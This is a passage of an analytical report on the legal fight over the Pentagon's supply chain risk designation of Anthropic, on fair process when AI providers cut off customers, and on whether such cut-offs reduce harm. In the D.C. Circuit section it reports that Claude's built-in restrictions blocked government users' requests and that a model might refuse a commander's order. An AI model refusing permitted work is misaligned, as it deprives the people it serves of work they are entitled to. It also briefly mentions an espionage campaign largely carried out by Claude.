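She found unusually direct evidence of the motive. When Hegseth announced the designation, he accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Hegseth and Trump announced their measures the day after Amodei published his refusal, before the department had written its risk assessment.

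The government said it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe this, partly because the department had accepted the two limits for about two years and had given Anthropic a high security clearance during that time. Nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public.

Another of Lin's reasons is weaker. In a court filing months later, the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms would not have saved the company. But when Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, he offered Anthropic the chance to avoid the threatened action by accepting those terms, which suggests that the contract term mattered a lot to him. Its importance to him does not explain why he also tried to stop the military's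 suppliers from doing any business with Anthropic.

The government has more freedom when it manages its own contracts than when it regulates the public. In contracting cases, courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's practical interests under the *Pickering* test, named after a 1968 Supreme Court case. Lin thought the test did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract and had tried to make an example of Anthropic. She added that the government would also fail the test, because it had no evidence that such broad measures were necessary.

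At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin wrote that earlier decisions had settled the question, because criticism of the government is at the centre of what the First Amendment protects.

### No hearing before the penalty

The Fifth Amendment entitles people and companies to fair procedure before the federal government takes away certain rights. Damage to reputation alone is not enough to require that procedure, but it can be when it comes with a loss of legal status. Anthropic had lost its eligibility for federal work, and the government had officially labelled it a danger to national security.

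Lin relied on a decision the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that, unless it has a specific reason for urgency, the government must first notify a company, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply. Anthropic had received none of this. The Pentagon gave it 30 days to appeal, but only after the designation had taken effect, and the company did not see Michael's memo until it sued.

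A reply from Anthropic could have made a difference. Michael feared that the company might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to do so. Lin did not consider the government's later worry about flaws in future models urgent, because the department decides when to install those models.

### The designation and the ban on contractors

Lin also ruled that the designation violated § 3252. She read the definition as covering hidden attacks by an adversary, not an open argument about contract terms. Otherwise, she reasoned, the secretary could designate any supplier he found stubborn or hard to trust. The government asked her to defer to its predictions about security, but she said that even the greatest deference could not make up for the lack of any articulable reason to expect sabotage.

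The department had also made procedural mistakes. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were not available, but neither the file nor his six identical letters to Congress discussed any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganisation had given his office the job, but the department had not changed its rules to match.

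Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with Anthropic was even harder to defend. Government lawyers admitted that no law allowed it, then argued that he could not have meant what he said. Lin took the ban literally because Hegseth had never withdrawn it and the department could quietly stop hiring companies that ignored it.

The lawyers had already described a much narrower rule in court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War "Supply Chain Risk" Designation*, they said the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers. They said a contractor could even use it as a general tool to write software for a national security system, unless the department separately objected.

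Anthropic completely lost its claim that Trump had no authority from Congress or the constitution to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had barely developed the argument. Anthropic also lost part of its claim that individual agencies had imposed an unlawful sanction. It won against the Pentagon and eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five that had taken only interim steps, including NASA and the health department, and against a few other defendants that had done nothing.

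Lin decided to strike down the designation and permanently bar agencies from carrying out the unlawful measures, leaving the exact terms to a separate order. She refused to delay the injunction for a week. The government did not have to buy anything from Anthropic, and it could still end its contracts by lawful means.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute and filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. A much wider group supported Anthropic there, including former judges, retired military leaders, the American Civil Liberties Union and Catholic theologians.

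### The D.C. Circuit's decision

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected both of Anthropic's petitions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

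Katsas started from the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude to stop it from doing certain tasks. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. A commander could therefore reasonably worry that Claude would refuse an order. This worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote access, because a model can refuse a request on a sealed network.

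Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors. The majority disagreed. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. Under these definitions, a supplier can create a risk even if it acts openly and for good reasons. CCIA quotes the majority's conclusion that the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

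The judges also rejected the claim of retaliation. They found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. This is a plausible account of how the dispute began, but a less complete answer to Lin, who had relied mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the department's demand rather than on its general views about regulation.

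On procedure, the majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. The judges presumably gave weight to the review that ended in June. In the Hesai case, the D.C. Circuit had required advance notice but allowed an exception for urgent cases, and the department had designated Anthropic under the 2018 law's urgent procedure. This part of the case therefore depends largely on whether there was a real emergency. It is hard to see an immediate danger, because Anthropic had offered to help with a handover and Hegseth wanted it to keep supplying the department for up to six months.

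### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of supply chain risk. She thought Congress had written the 2018 law to deal with "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had told the department exactly what it would not allow. (Clearinghouse's summary has her arguing that Anthropic did meet the definition, but the passages that CCIA quotes show the opposite.)

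Henderson objected that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable. Under that definition, such a company would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product. This is a serious problem for AI suppliers in particular, because developers train nearly all commercial models to refuse some requests.

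Her dissent addressed only the statute, so Lin is the only judge in these cases to have ruled that the government violated the First or Fifth Amendment.

### How the courts read the same events

| Point | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|
| The government's motive | To punish Anthropic for criticising it publicly | To respond to the refusal of an essential contract term |
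| Restrictions on Claude | Contractual limits that Anthropic could not enforce on military systems | Limits built into the model, which had blocked government tasks |
| The overseas operation | An executive asked a question, and Amodei later said the company had no objection | A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use |
| Supply chain risk | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary (§ 3252) | Control over what a system will do, whatever the supplier's motive (§ 4713) |
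| Notice | None before the penalty, and no emergency to excuse this | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Deference on security | Officials still need some basis for their fears | The president and the secretary decide how to balance the risks |

The different definitions explain some of the disagreement. A supplier that openly limits its product might "manipulate" a system without "subverting" it, so the department could in theory lose under one law and win under the other. The wording of the statutes cannot explain the disagreement over motive, because the same constitution applies in both courts.

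The courts also disagreed about how much the refusals mattered. Lin treated one known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem Anthropic had fixed. That refusal involved the commercial Claude, so it is fairly weak evidence about the military version. But Lin's description of the limits as contractual does not fully answer Katsas either, because the military version kept some of the training that shapes what Claude will and will not do.

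### What a supplier can refuse

Under both rulings, a company can turn down a government contract and the government can buy from someone else. The rulings differ on what else officials can do to a company that refuses.

A company might sell translation software to the Army, forbid its use in interrogations and defend this rule in newspaper interviews. Under Lin's reasoning, the Army could end the contract because it wants software without that limit, but it could not retaliate for the interviews by having the company expelled from every federal agency or telling the company's other customers to drop it.

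The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would allow a bigger penalty. If the software refused to translate an interrogation, the defence secretary could treat the refusal as a supply chain risk and bar the company from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them, even if the company had fully disclosed the limit. The company could still argue that the secretary was really retaliating for its interviews, but this would be hard to prove if the department could point to a contract term it considered essential.

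The majority's definition seems to fit the safeguards that OpenAI says it runs on the Pentagon's classified cloud at least as well as it fits Claude's restrictions. The department agreed to OpenAI's terms, so it has little reason to complain now, but a future secretary might find the same safeguards unreasonable. That risk gives suppliers a reason to rely on contractual promises instead of filters, even though this would make their limits harder to enforce.

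Anthropic's financial loss is uncertain. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the department by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to reports that the company was still growing in April and June. Lin gave this little weight because her order had already suspended most of the measures by then. The D.C. Circuit upheld only one designation, so the loss should be smaller than Anthropic's estimate.

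Customers may go further than the law requires, as companies often do with sanctions. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for its commercial customers might drop it just to avoid proving that none of its Pentagon work depends on it.

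### Rehearing and appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also says Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the court's decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and Lin's ruling.

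In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (20 November 2026), Morse predicts that the full court will probably take the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a short record, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a divided panel and a conflicting decision in California make this petition stronger than most.

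Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's August decision. The government had already appealed her March order to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, and the two sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit. If the two courts disagree about retaliation, the Supreme Court will have a good reason to review the issue.

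The two rulings had different outcomes, and the rehearing petition was still undecided in late November. As December began, the department could exclude Claude from its systems and its contractors' work on them under the 2018 law. The D.C. Circuit's decision did not revive Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's wider ban on contractors, because the court had not reviewed them. Even if Anthropic wins a rehearing, it may not regain its Pentagon business, because the department has already replaced Claude and no judge has required it to buy Claude again.

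## Legitimacy and fair process for the customer

The courts in San Francisco and Washington ruled on what the US government may do to a supplier that limits the use of its product. They did not decide whether a private company should set such limits for an elected government. People who think companies should can still object to how providers treat the customers they exclude.

### The democratic case against supplier limits

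An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) compares Anthropic to a mechanic who tunes a fighter jet but isn't asked to approve its flight path. It argues that a company's special ethical rules undermine civilian control of the military, because voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Thayer makes a narrower argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming part of military systems while reserving "a private veto over lawful operations". An army can plan around a firm that never sells to it, but it may find out too late that a tool it depends on won't do what a commander needs.

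The Pentagon also has a practical reason to want to avoid fixed limits, since nobody can predict what the next war will require. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) points out that AI-enabled strike systems in Ukraine already engage targets at three to four times the usual rate, sometimes without meaningful human oversight.

The best reply is that "veto" is too strong a word. The Pentagon could buy another model, and it replaced Claude in about seven months. Congress could also pass a law requiring suppliers to drop such limits. Anthropic's two limits were in its policy from the start, so the department knew about them when it bought Claude. The mechanic comparison is weak too, because we would expect a mechanic to refuse to certify a jet for speeds at which its wings might fail. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was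 largely about reliability, though his objection to surveillance was not.

But this reply depends on the state being able to buy from another supplier. If the few companies with leading models all adopted the same limit, they would in effect be deciding national policy. Small Wars Journal calls the present system "regulation by contract", a phrase it takes from legal scholars, and complains that the rules for military AI can end up depending on a founder's conscience. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the Pentagon's preferred contracts. Voters did not choose the "any lawful use" clause either, and officials negotiated different terms with OpenAI and Google.

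### The case for supplier limits

Some defenders of Anthropic rely on freedom to contract. In *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), TechNet and three other trade associations treat the dispute as an ordinary disagreement about commercial terms. They warn that companies will reconsider selling to the government if officials can turn such a disagreement into a security designation. The associations have an interest in this argument because their members want to sell on their own terms, but the military would also lose out if good suppliers stayed away. Thayer could answer that the freedom to refuse a sale does not include a right to stay and set the rules. That would be a good answer to a company that added restrictions after the military had come to depend on it, but in this case the department wanted to change the terms.

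A developer also knows things about its model that the customer does not, and Amodei relied on such knowledge when he objected to autonomous weapons. But the military knows more about combat, and the Internet Governance Project calls Anthropic's term "fully autonomous weapons" technically imprecise. A company that understands its model may still misjudge how soldiers would use it. Its knowledge clearly justifies a warning, but it is a weaker reason to forbid a use that the military has tested and is willing to risk. However, the civilians whom a mistake might kill have not agreed to that risk.

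A company can also refuse to take part in abuses, whatever it knows about the product. Microsoft did not need to be an expert on intelligence to decide that it would not store phone calls collected through mass surveillance. But another company might use the same freedom to punish a government whose politics it dislikes, which is a good reason for companies to base refusals on recognised human rights standards rather than their own preferences.

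Finally, the law may lag behind the technology. Amodei's example was the government's legal purchase of Americans' location records. But Congress may have left this gap on purpose, and a company that fills it is making policy without a mandate. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) recommends new laws against military activities the public finds unacceptable, and stronger legal protections in procurement. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* would leave final authority over lawful use with the Pentagon, but says limits built into a model can be a useful second safeguard against error.

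New laws would be the best solution, but a supplier has to decide what to do before Congress acts. An open refusal is much easier to reconcile with democracy than a hidden one, because Congress can debate and overrule a published limit, and the department can buy from another supplier.

### Undemocratic states and people without a vote

The democratic argument has little force when the customer does not answer to voters. Facebook did not override the will of Myanmar's people when it banned the generals who had just overthrown their elected government. But an AI provider would still need to decide which governments count as democratic, which is hard because many hold elections but jail their opponents. It could avoid that decision by judging conduct instead, for example with a rule against mass surveillance of civilians that applies to elected governments and juntas alike.

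Elections also protect only the people who can vote in them. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote for the Israeli government whose intelligence unit stored their calls, so that government's democratic mandate is little evidence that the surveillance was acceptable to them. Anthropic's limit on surveillance looks oddly placed by this standard, because it protects Americans, who can vote and sue, but not foreigners, who usually can do neither. One defence of the limit is that mass surveillance at home can damage democracy by exposing journalists and opposition politicians, which makes elections a poor remedy.

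### What the United Nations asks of companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, offer companies a common but non-binding standard. Under them, every company should respect human rights beyond what national law requires, so a customer's assurance that a use is legal is not enough to meet this standard. The principles also count dealings with states among the business relationships a company can have.

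A company's duties depend on how closely it is involved in the harm. For example, a police force might use a translation model to read the messages of peaceful dissidents. If the provider knowingly built a special version for this purpose, it is contributing to the abuse and should stop. If the police bought an ordinary subscription and hid their purpose, the abuse is only linked to the provider's product, and the provider should try to influence the police. The line between contributing to abuse and being linked to it is often unclear. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, which summarises a UN paper on technology companies, says that a company may be contributing even when someone else uses its product to do the harm. A provider that learns of the abuse and carries on as before will find it hard to argue that it is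 merely linked to it.

Under the principles, leverage is the ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing the harm. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should try to gain some, such as by offering incentives or working with others. If it cannot gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm to human rights that leaving might cause. Facebook made a similar allowance when it exempted Myanmar's health and education ministries from its 2021 ban. A company that stays while the abuse continues should be able to show what it is doing to reduce it, and should accept the damage to its reputation or finances.

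Under the principles, companies should also start early, because a contract can reduce the risk before any harm occurs. Anthropic did this by writing its limits into its agreements, even if it could not check compliance. Microsoft's narrow cut-off fits the principles fairly well, because the company ended the services involved in the surveillance and kept a relationship through which it could press for change. But companies should also track whether their response works, partly by asking the people affected. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the surveillance from moving elsewhere on Azure.

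These principles are meant to protect people a customer might harm, but they offer little to a customer that thinks the provider has made a mistake.

### How providers treat the customers they exclude

A fair process starts with a rule published in advance. Before acting, the provider should tell the customer what it intends to do and why, and share enough of the evidence for the customer to reply properly. Someone who did not make the decision should be able to review it. The penalty should be no broader than the breach requires, and the provider should treat other states that do the same thing in the same way.

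The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms with what Microsoft did in the Israeli case.

| Element | OpenAI's terms | Anthropic's terms | Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule | Yes, plus a broad power to act against risks | Yes, including location and ownership | Standard terms against mass surveillance of civilians |
| Notice | Businesses: reasonable efforts to warn before a suspension | Businesses: reasonable efforts to give notice, perhaps after a suspension | Days before the public announcement |
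| Reasons | Businesses: notice of a breach before termination | Businesses: details of a breach before termination | Storage of surveillance data |
| Evidence | No promise to share it | No promise to share it | Unclear what the ministry saw |
| Reply | Appeal to OpenAI | Appeal to Anthropic | A chance to show compliance, but unclear when |
| Outside review | Arbitration | Arbitration | A law firm hired by Microsoft |
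| Proportion | A promise to act narrowly in security emergencies | Power to suspend part or all of the service | Selected subscriptions only |
| Consistency between states | No promise | No promise | Unknown |

Individuals get less protection than businesses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover users outside Europe, let the company close an account if a user's activity "could cause risk or harm to OpenAI, our users, or anyone else". The terms don't require OpenAI to warn the user first or explain its decision, although OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* describes warnings as an opportunity to change behaviour. Users who think the decision is wrong can appeal to the company's support team.

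OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for businesses gives a customer 30 days to correct a serious breach before OpenAI terminates the contract. OpenAI may also ask the customer to suspend one offending user, which can let the others keep access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* include a similar 30-day period. But both companies can suspend a customer much faster than they can terminate its contract, and the difference may not matter to a ministry that has lost its service. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken the rules, or even if the customer has done nothing wrong, for instance if serving it would become materially more expensive.

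Anthropic's own safety team handles appeals, according to the company's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*. Users fill out a form while logged in to the banned account, and members of a suspended organisation can request a review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, about 36 for every 1,000 bans. The company reversed its decision 1,700 times, in about 3% of appeals. That could mean it rarely makes mistakes, or that its staff are reluctant to overrule colleagues. The figures do not show how state-linked customers fared.

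Google's acceptable use policy for its cloud forbids illegal activity and violations of other people's legal rights (Google, 2025). Its terms for Google Maps Platform give customers notice and 24 hours to correct a violation before a suspension, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. A software firm could fix a wrong setting in that time, but a ministry might need longer just to find the right lawyer. Israel's contract under Project Nimbus reportedly forbids Google from suspending it at all. A small state with less to spend is unlikely to get such terms, so bargaining power alone can produce unequal treatment.

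Equal enforcement is even harder to check. An Israeli official could reasonably ask whether Microsoft would cut off an American agency that stored foreigners' phone calls in bulk. To answer, outsiders would need to know how Microsoft had handled similar complaints about other governments.

### What the law adds

Constitutional due process binds the state, not private companies. Anthropic could complain in court that the Pentagon had given it no hearing, but a business that Anthropic bans has no such constitutional claim against Anthropic. The constitution can still matter if officials force a provider to act against a customer. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. WikiLeaks might have tried a similar argument in 2010, but questions from a senator's staff are much weaker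 evidence of coercion than a threat.

The customer's main protection is therefore its contract, and standard contracts favour the provider. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses caused by a suspension. For most other claims, its terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A ministry that pays $100,000 a year for Claude and runs its benefits system on it could normally recover at most $100,000, even if rebuilding the system cost millions.

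A quick court order to restore the service would help the customer more. Anthropic normally requires arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and San Francisco for others, but its terms allow a customer to seek such an order. Nayara Energy sought one against Microsoft in India and had its services back within days.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires companies that store users' content to give reasons when they close an account because the content was illegal or broke their terms. Online platforms, which also spread content to the public, must offer a free complaints process. Their users can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions are not binding.

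It is unclear how well these rules fit a chatbot. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude's consumer service fall within the act. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission based the designation on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. The status of its ordinary chat function is unsettled.

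By January 2027 OpenAI must assess the risks its service poses to elections and fundamental rights, and submit to independent audits. These duties don't give a banned user the right to see the evidence behind the ban. Vetted researchers will be able to request data about these risks, and could perhaps use it to study mistaken bans over suspected influence operations, if OpenAI accepts that the data is relevant.

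The act also leaves out many customers in these disputes. A company that loses access because of its Chinese owners may have no right to be told why, because the decision has nothing to do with its content. Israel's defence ministry probably could not have relied on the act either. Its data was in the Netherlands, but the act protects users based or located in the EU.

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps more with the consequences of a cut-off, but does not oblige a provider to keep an unwanted customer. Cloud providers must let customers take their data to a competitor, though a ministry could not take the provider's model with it. The act also restricts unfair data terms that one business imposes on another, such as a right to end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. A ministry may not count as a business, however, and a provider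 that suspects abuse will say that its grounds are serious.

### Secret evidence and independent review

Providers have a good reason to keep some evidence secret. If OpenAI tells a covert operator exactly how it connected a group of accounts, the operator can avoid the same mistake next time. A Chinese blogger pointed out a similar risk with Anthropic's article on its defences against copying.

The risk does not justify saying nothing. OpenAI already publishes a good deal of evidence in its reports, so it can hardly claim that every detail is too dangerous to share. It could tell a banned user, "We believe you posted political comments as several invented people", without revealing how it found out. Someone who really was running fake accounts would learn little from this, while a student whose essays had triggered the ban would know what to explain.

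Secrecy is harder to defend when the customer is a government that uses the service openly. Israel's defence ministry already knew which subscriptions it had and what it stored in them, so Microsoft could safely have shown it the billing records. Microsoft could have summarised internal emails, which are more sensitive because they might help the ministry identify employees who had spoken to journalists.

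If the evidence has to stay secret, an independent reviewer could examine it in confidence. British courts do something similar in some national security cases. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but generally cannot discuss it with that person afterwards. The reviewer could read the customer's prompts, question the investigators and tell the customer only whether the account ban was justified.

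Reviewers could not check every ban, but they could check all the cases involving government customers and a random sample of the rest. If they sampled 400 of the roughly 50,000 appeals that Anthropic rejected in late 2025 and found 20 mistakes, the 5% error rate would suggest about 2,500 mistakes in all. Outsiders would learn much more from a published estimate of this kind than from the number of appeals that Anthropic upheld.

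The timing of warnings and reviews should depend on the danger. A provider that finds a user hacking a bank with its model should cut them off at once and arrange a review afterwards. It has less justification for cutting off a ministry without warning over a disputed use that has continued for years, unless a warning would let the ministry hide evidence or harm more people in the meantime.

The choice of reviewer also matters. Microsoft's law firm was independent of the sales staff, but Microsoft hired it and defined its task. A panel funded by several providers, with members on fixed terms, would have less reason to please any one provider. Foreign governments would be more likely to trust the panel if some members came from outside the United States, but those members might not be allowed to see evidence from American classified networks.

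## Whether the leverage makes anyone safer

A cut-off makes people safer only if it leads to less harm, including its side effects, than continued access would have. A provider that follows a fair process and cuts off the right customer can still protect nobody, because the customer may carry on with another model. The effect can only be estimated, since nobody can observe what the customer would have done with continued access.

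People also disagree about what counts as harm. Unit 8200's recordings reportedly helped both prevent attacks on Israelis and plan lethal air strikes. A provider can reasonably refuse to take part in an abuse it cannot stop, but its refusal does not by itself make the victims safer.

### Four possible effects

A cut-off has its most direct effect when the customer cannot replace the service in time. When Starlink failed near Kherson, Ukraine's artillery units could not find another network in the middle of a battle. More often the customer can find a replacement, and the cut-off only adds cost and delay, as it did for the Pentagon, which needed about seven months to replace Claude.

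A cut-off may also deter other customers. A foreign intelligence agency that read about Unit 8200 might decide not to store intercepted calls on a commercial cloud. But if the agency bought its own servers and kept listening, Microsoft's cut-off would not have prevented any of its surveillance.

Finally, a provider may change a customer's behaviour just by threatening to cut off service. When the threat works, the customer keeps the service and the public may never hear about the dispute. The known cases therefore probably make threats look less effective than they are.

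### Estimating the harm averted

Suppose a model adds harm *h* each month to whatever a customer is doing. After a cut-off, the customer takes *D* months to put a substitute in place, and the substitute restores a share *q* of the model's effect. Over a period of *T* months, the cut-off averts:

*hD* + (1 − *q*)*h*(*T* − *D*)

While the customer has no model, a cutoff prevents all the harm the model would have added. In the remaining months, when the customer has a substitute, the cutoff prevents only the part of that harm that the substitute doesn't bring back.

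The numbers in the table are invented. In each case *h* is 10 units of harm a month and *T* is 12 months, so continued access would have added 120 units.

| Invented customer | *D* | *q* | Averted before replacement | Averted afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A propagandist who switches to another chatbot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 5 | 11.5 | 16.5 (14%) |
| A ministry that has to rebuild a specialised system | 6 | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 90 (75%) |
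| A propagandist who finds a better chatbot | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5 | −11.5 | −6.5 |

In the last case the cut-off makes things slightly worse, because the customer would otherwise have stayed with a weaker model. This can easily happen in a market where the leading developer changes every few months.

A real case is closer to the ministry's result if the customer has built a lot of software around the model, needs an ability that few models have, or gets no warning. It is closer to the first propagandist's result if a rival sells something similar or the customer has prepared a backup. Both results can apply to the same customer. Unit 8200 moved its recordings before Microsoft acted, so *D* was close to zero for storage, but replacing the tools that searched and transcribed them may have taken months.

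The effect of a cut-off also depends on how much time the army has to find a substitute. If a battle ends before the army can find one, the cut-off removes the model's whole effect on that battle, however good the substitutes are.

The hardest number to estimate is usually *h*, the harm that the model itself adds. It was probably small for Dark Clark, whose operators mostly used ChatGPT for internal reports, and much larger in the espionage campaign that Claude largely carried out.

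The formula also leaves out side effects. If the first cut-off in the table caused innocent users the equivalent of 20 units of harm, it would do more harm than good, since it averted only 16.5.

### Evidence from banned accounts and websites

Social media bans have had large measurable effects. In *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2024) studied 165 bans and suspensions of 101 influencers. They measured Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which also capture interest in people who have moved to another platform. They compared each banned influencer with others who were banned later, assuming that attention to both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel.

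Removal had reduced attention by an estimated 63% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia after 12 months. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (46% to 75% for Google and 24% to 57% for Wikipedia), but even the lower bounds are substantial. Temporary suspensions had similar effects to permanent bans.

This evidence applies better to Facebook's ban on Myanmar's army chief than to OpenAI's account bans. Influencers who move to a smaller platform leave most of their audience behind, as Min Aung Hlaing did when he went to VK. A propagandist can switch from ChatGPT to another chatbot without losing any audience, because the audience was never on ChatGPT.

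Earlier studies also found that bans can backfire. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues cite research in which people banned from Twitter became more active and more toxic on Gab, a platform with looser rules. They also note that after Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler, its users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a wider review, concludes that removal reduces reach according to most research, although new accounts clearly associated with the banned person sometimes appear.

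Booter websites are a closer comparison to AI providers because they sell a capability. For a fee, a booter floods a victim's website with traffic until it stops working. In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters. Three days later, one of them was back among the world's million most popular sites, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). It had moved to an address that was registered that June and left unused until the seizure, so *D* in the formula was a few days.

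Other takedowns had similar results. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) reports that earlier interventions reduced booter activity considerably, but often only briefly, because customers moved to other booters. Some cybercrime forum users said they had given up, so the interventions may also have had a slight deterrent effect.

An AI account ban should be even less disruptive than these takedowns. The FBI shut down a supplier for all its customers, whereas OpenAI bans a few users from its own service and doesn't stop them from using other suppliers. Consistent with this, some operators returned to ChatGPT or already used several models.

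### When sanctions work

Economic sanctions are a better comparison for cut-offs of governments, because both aim to change a state's behaviour as well as to deprive it of something. The number of sanctions programmes in force rose from about 200 to about 600 in ten years, according to *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2025).

The New York Times (2022) describes a database in which researchers compared the stated goals of sanctions with official statements about whether the sanctions had achieved them. Sanctions at least partly achieved about half of their goals and fully achieved about 35%. Two of the researchers cautioned that such judgements are partly subjective. Governments also have a reason to call their own sanctions successful, and a state may give way for other reasons. Another database, running to 2005, includes threats that governments never carried out.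 Counting those threats raises the success rate, which supports the idea that much of the bargaining happens before anyone imposes a penalty.

Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, lists three conditions for sanctions to succeed. The country imposing them must be able to hurt the target and withstand the harm to itself, must credibly promise to lift them if the target complies, and must limit the target's access to alternatives. Gradual escalation and weak enforcement give the target time to adapt.

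AI providers can often bear the cost. Anthropic was willing to give up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales to Chinese-owned companies. Providers meet the other two conditions less well. A Chinese company cannot regain access to Claude by behaving better, because Anthropic restricts access based on ownership. And a single provider cannot stop its competitors from taking the customer.

The US government met all three conditions when it put export controls on Fable 5. Anthropic had no way around the order, and officials lifted it within 19 days, once the company made concessions. But the government was pressuring a company under its own jurisdiction, so the case is weak evidence that a provider could do the same to a state.

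### Chokepoints

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why some states can exert this kind of pressure. Global networks for money and information tend to develop hubs that carry most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information about others (the "panopticon effect") or to cut them off (the "chokepoint effect"), but only if its domestic institutions allow it to give the necessary orders.

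The paper tests the theory on two networks. In financial messaging, which banks use to arrange transfers, the United States and its allies together could watch the traffic and exclude a country. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information, but had no institutions for ordering them to cut other states off. The June 2026 order suggests this has changed for AI, at least for new hosted models, because officials found an export law they could apply within hours.

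An AI provider can also both watch users of its own service and cut them off, but it has to choose between the two, because it can watch a covert operator only while the account is open. Financial networks involve a similar choice, since a disconnected bank no longer sends messages that anyone can read.

A chokepoint works only if there is no good way around it. Farrell and Newman argue that large networks keep producing dominant hubs, while the scholars they disagree with expected dependence to become more equal over time as other hubs developed. Their argument fits the market for the most capable hosted models, which a few American companies control. It fits open-weight models much less well, because each downloaded copy works without the company that made it.

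### The gap between open-weight and leading models

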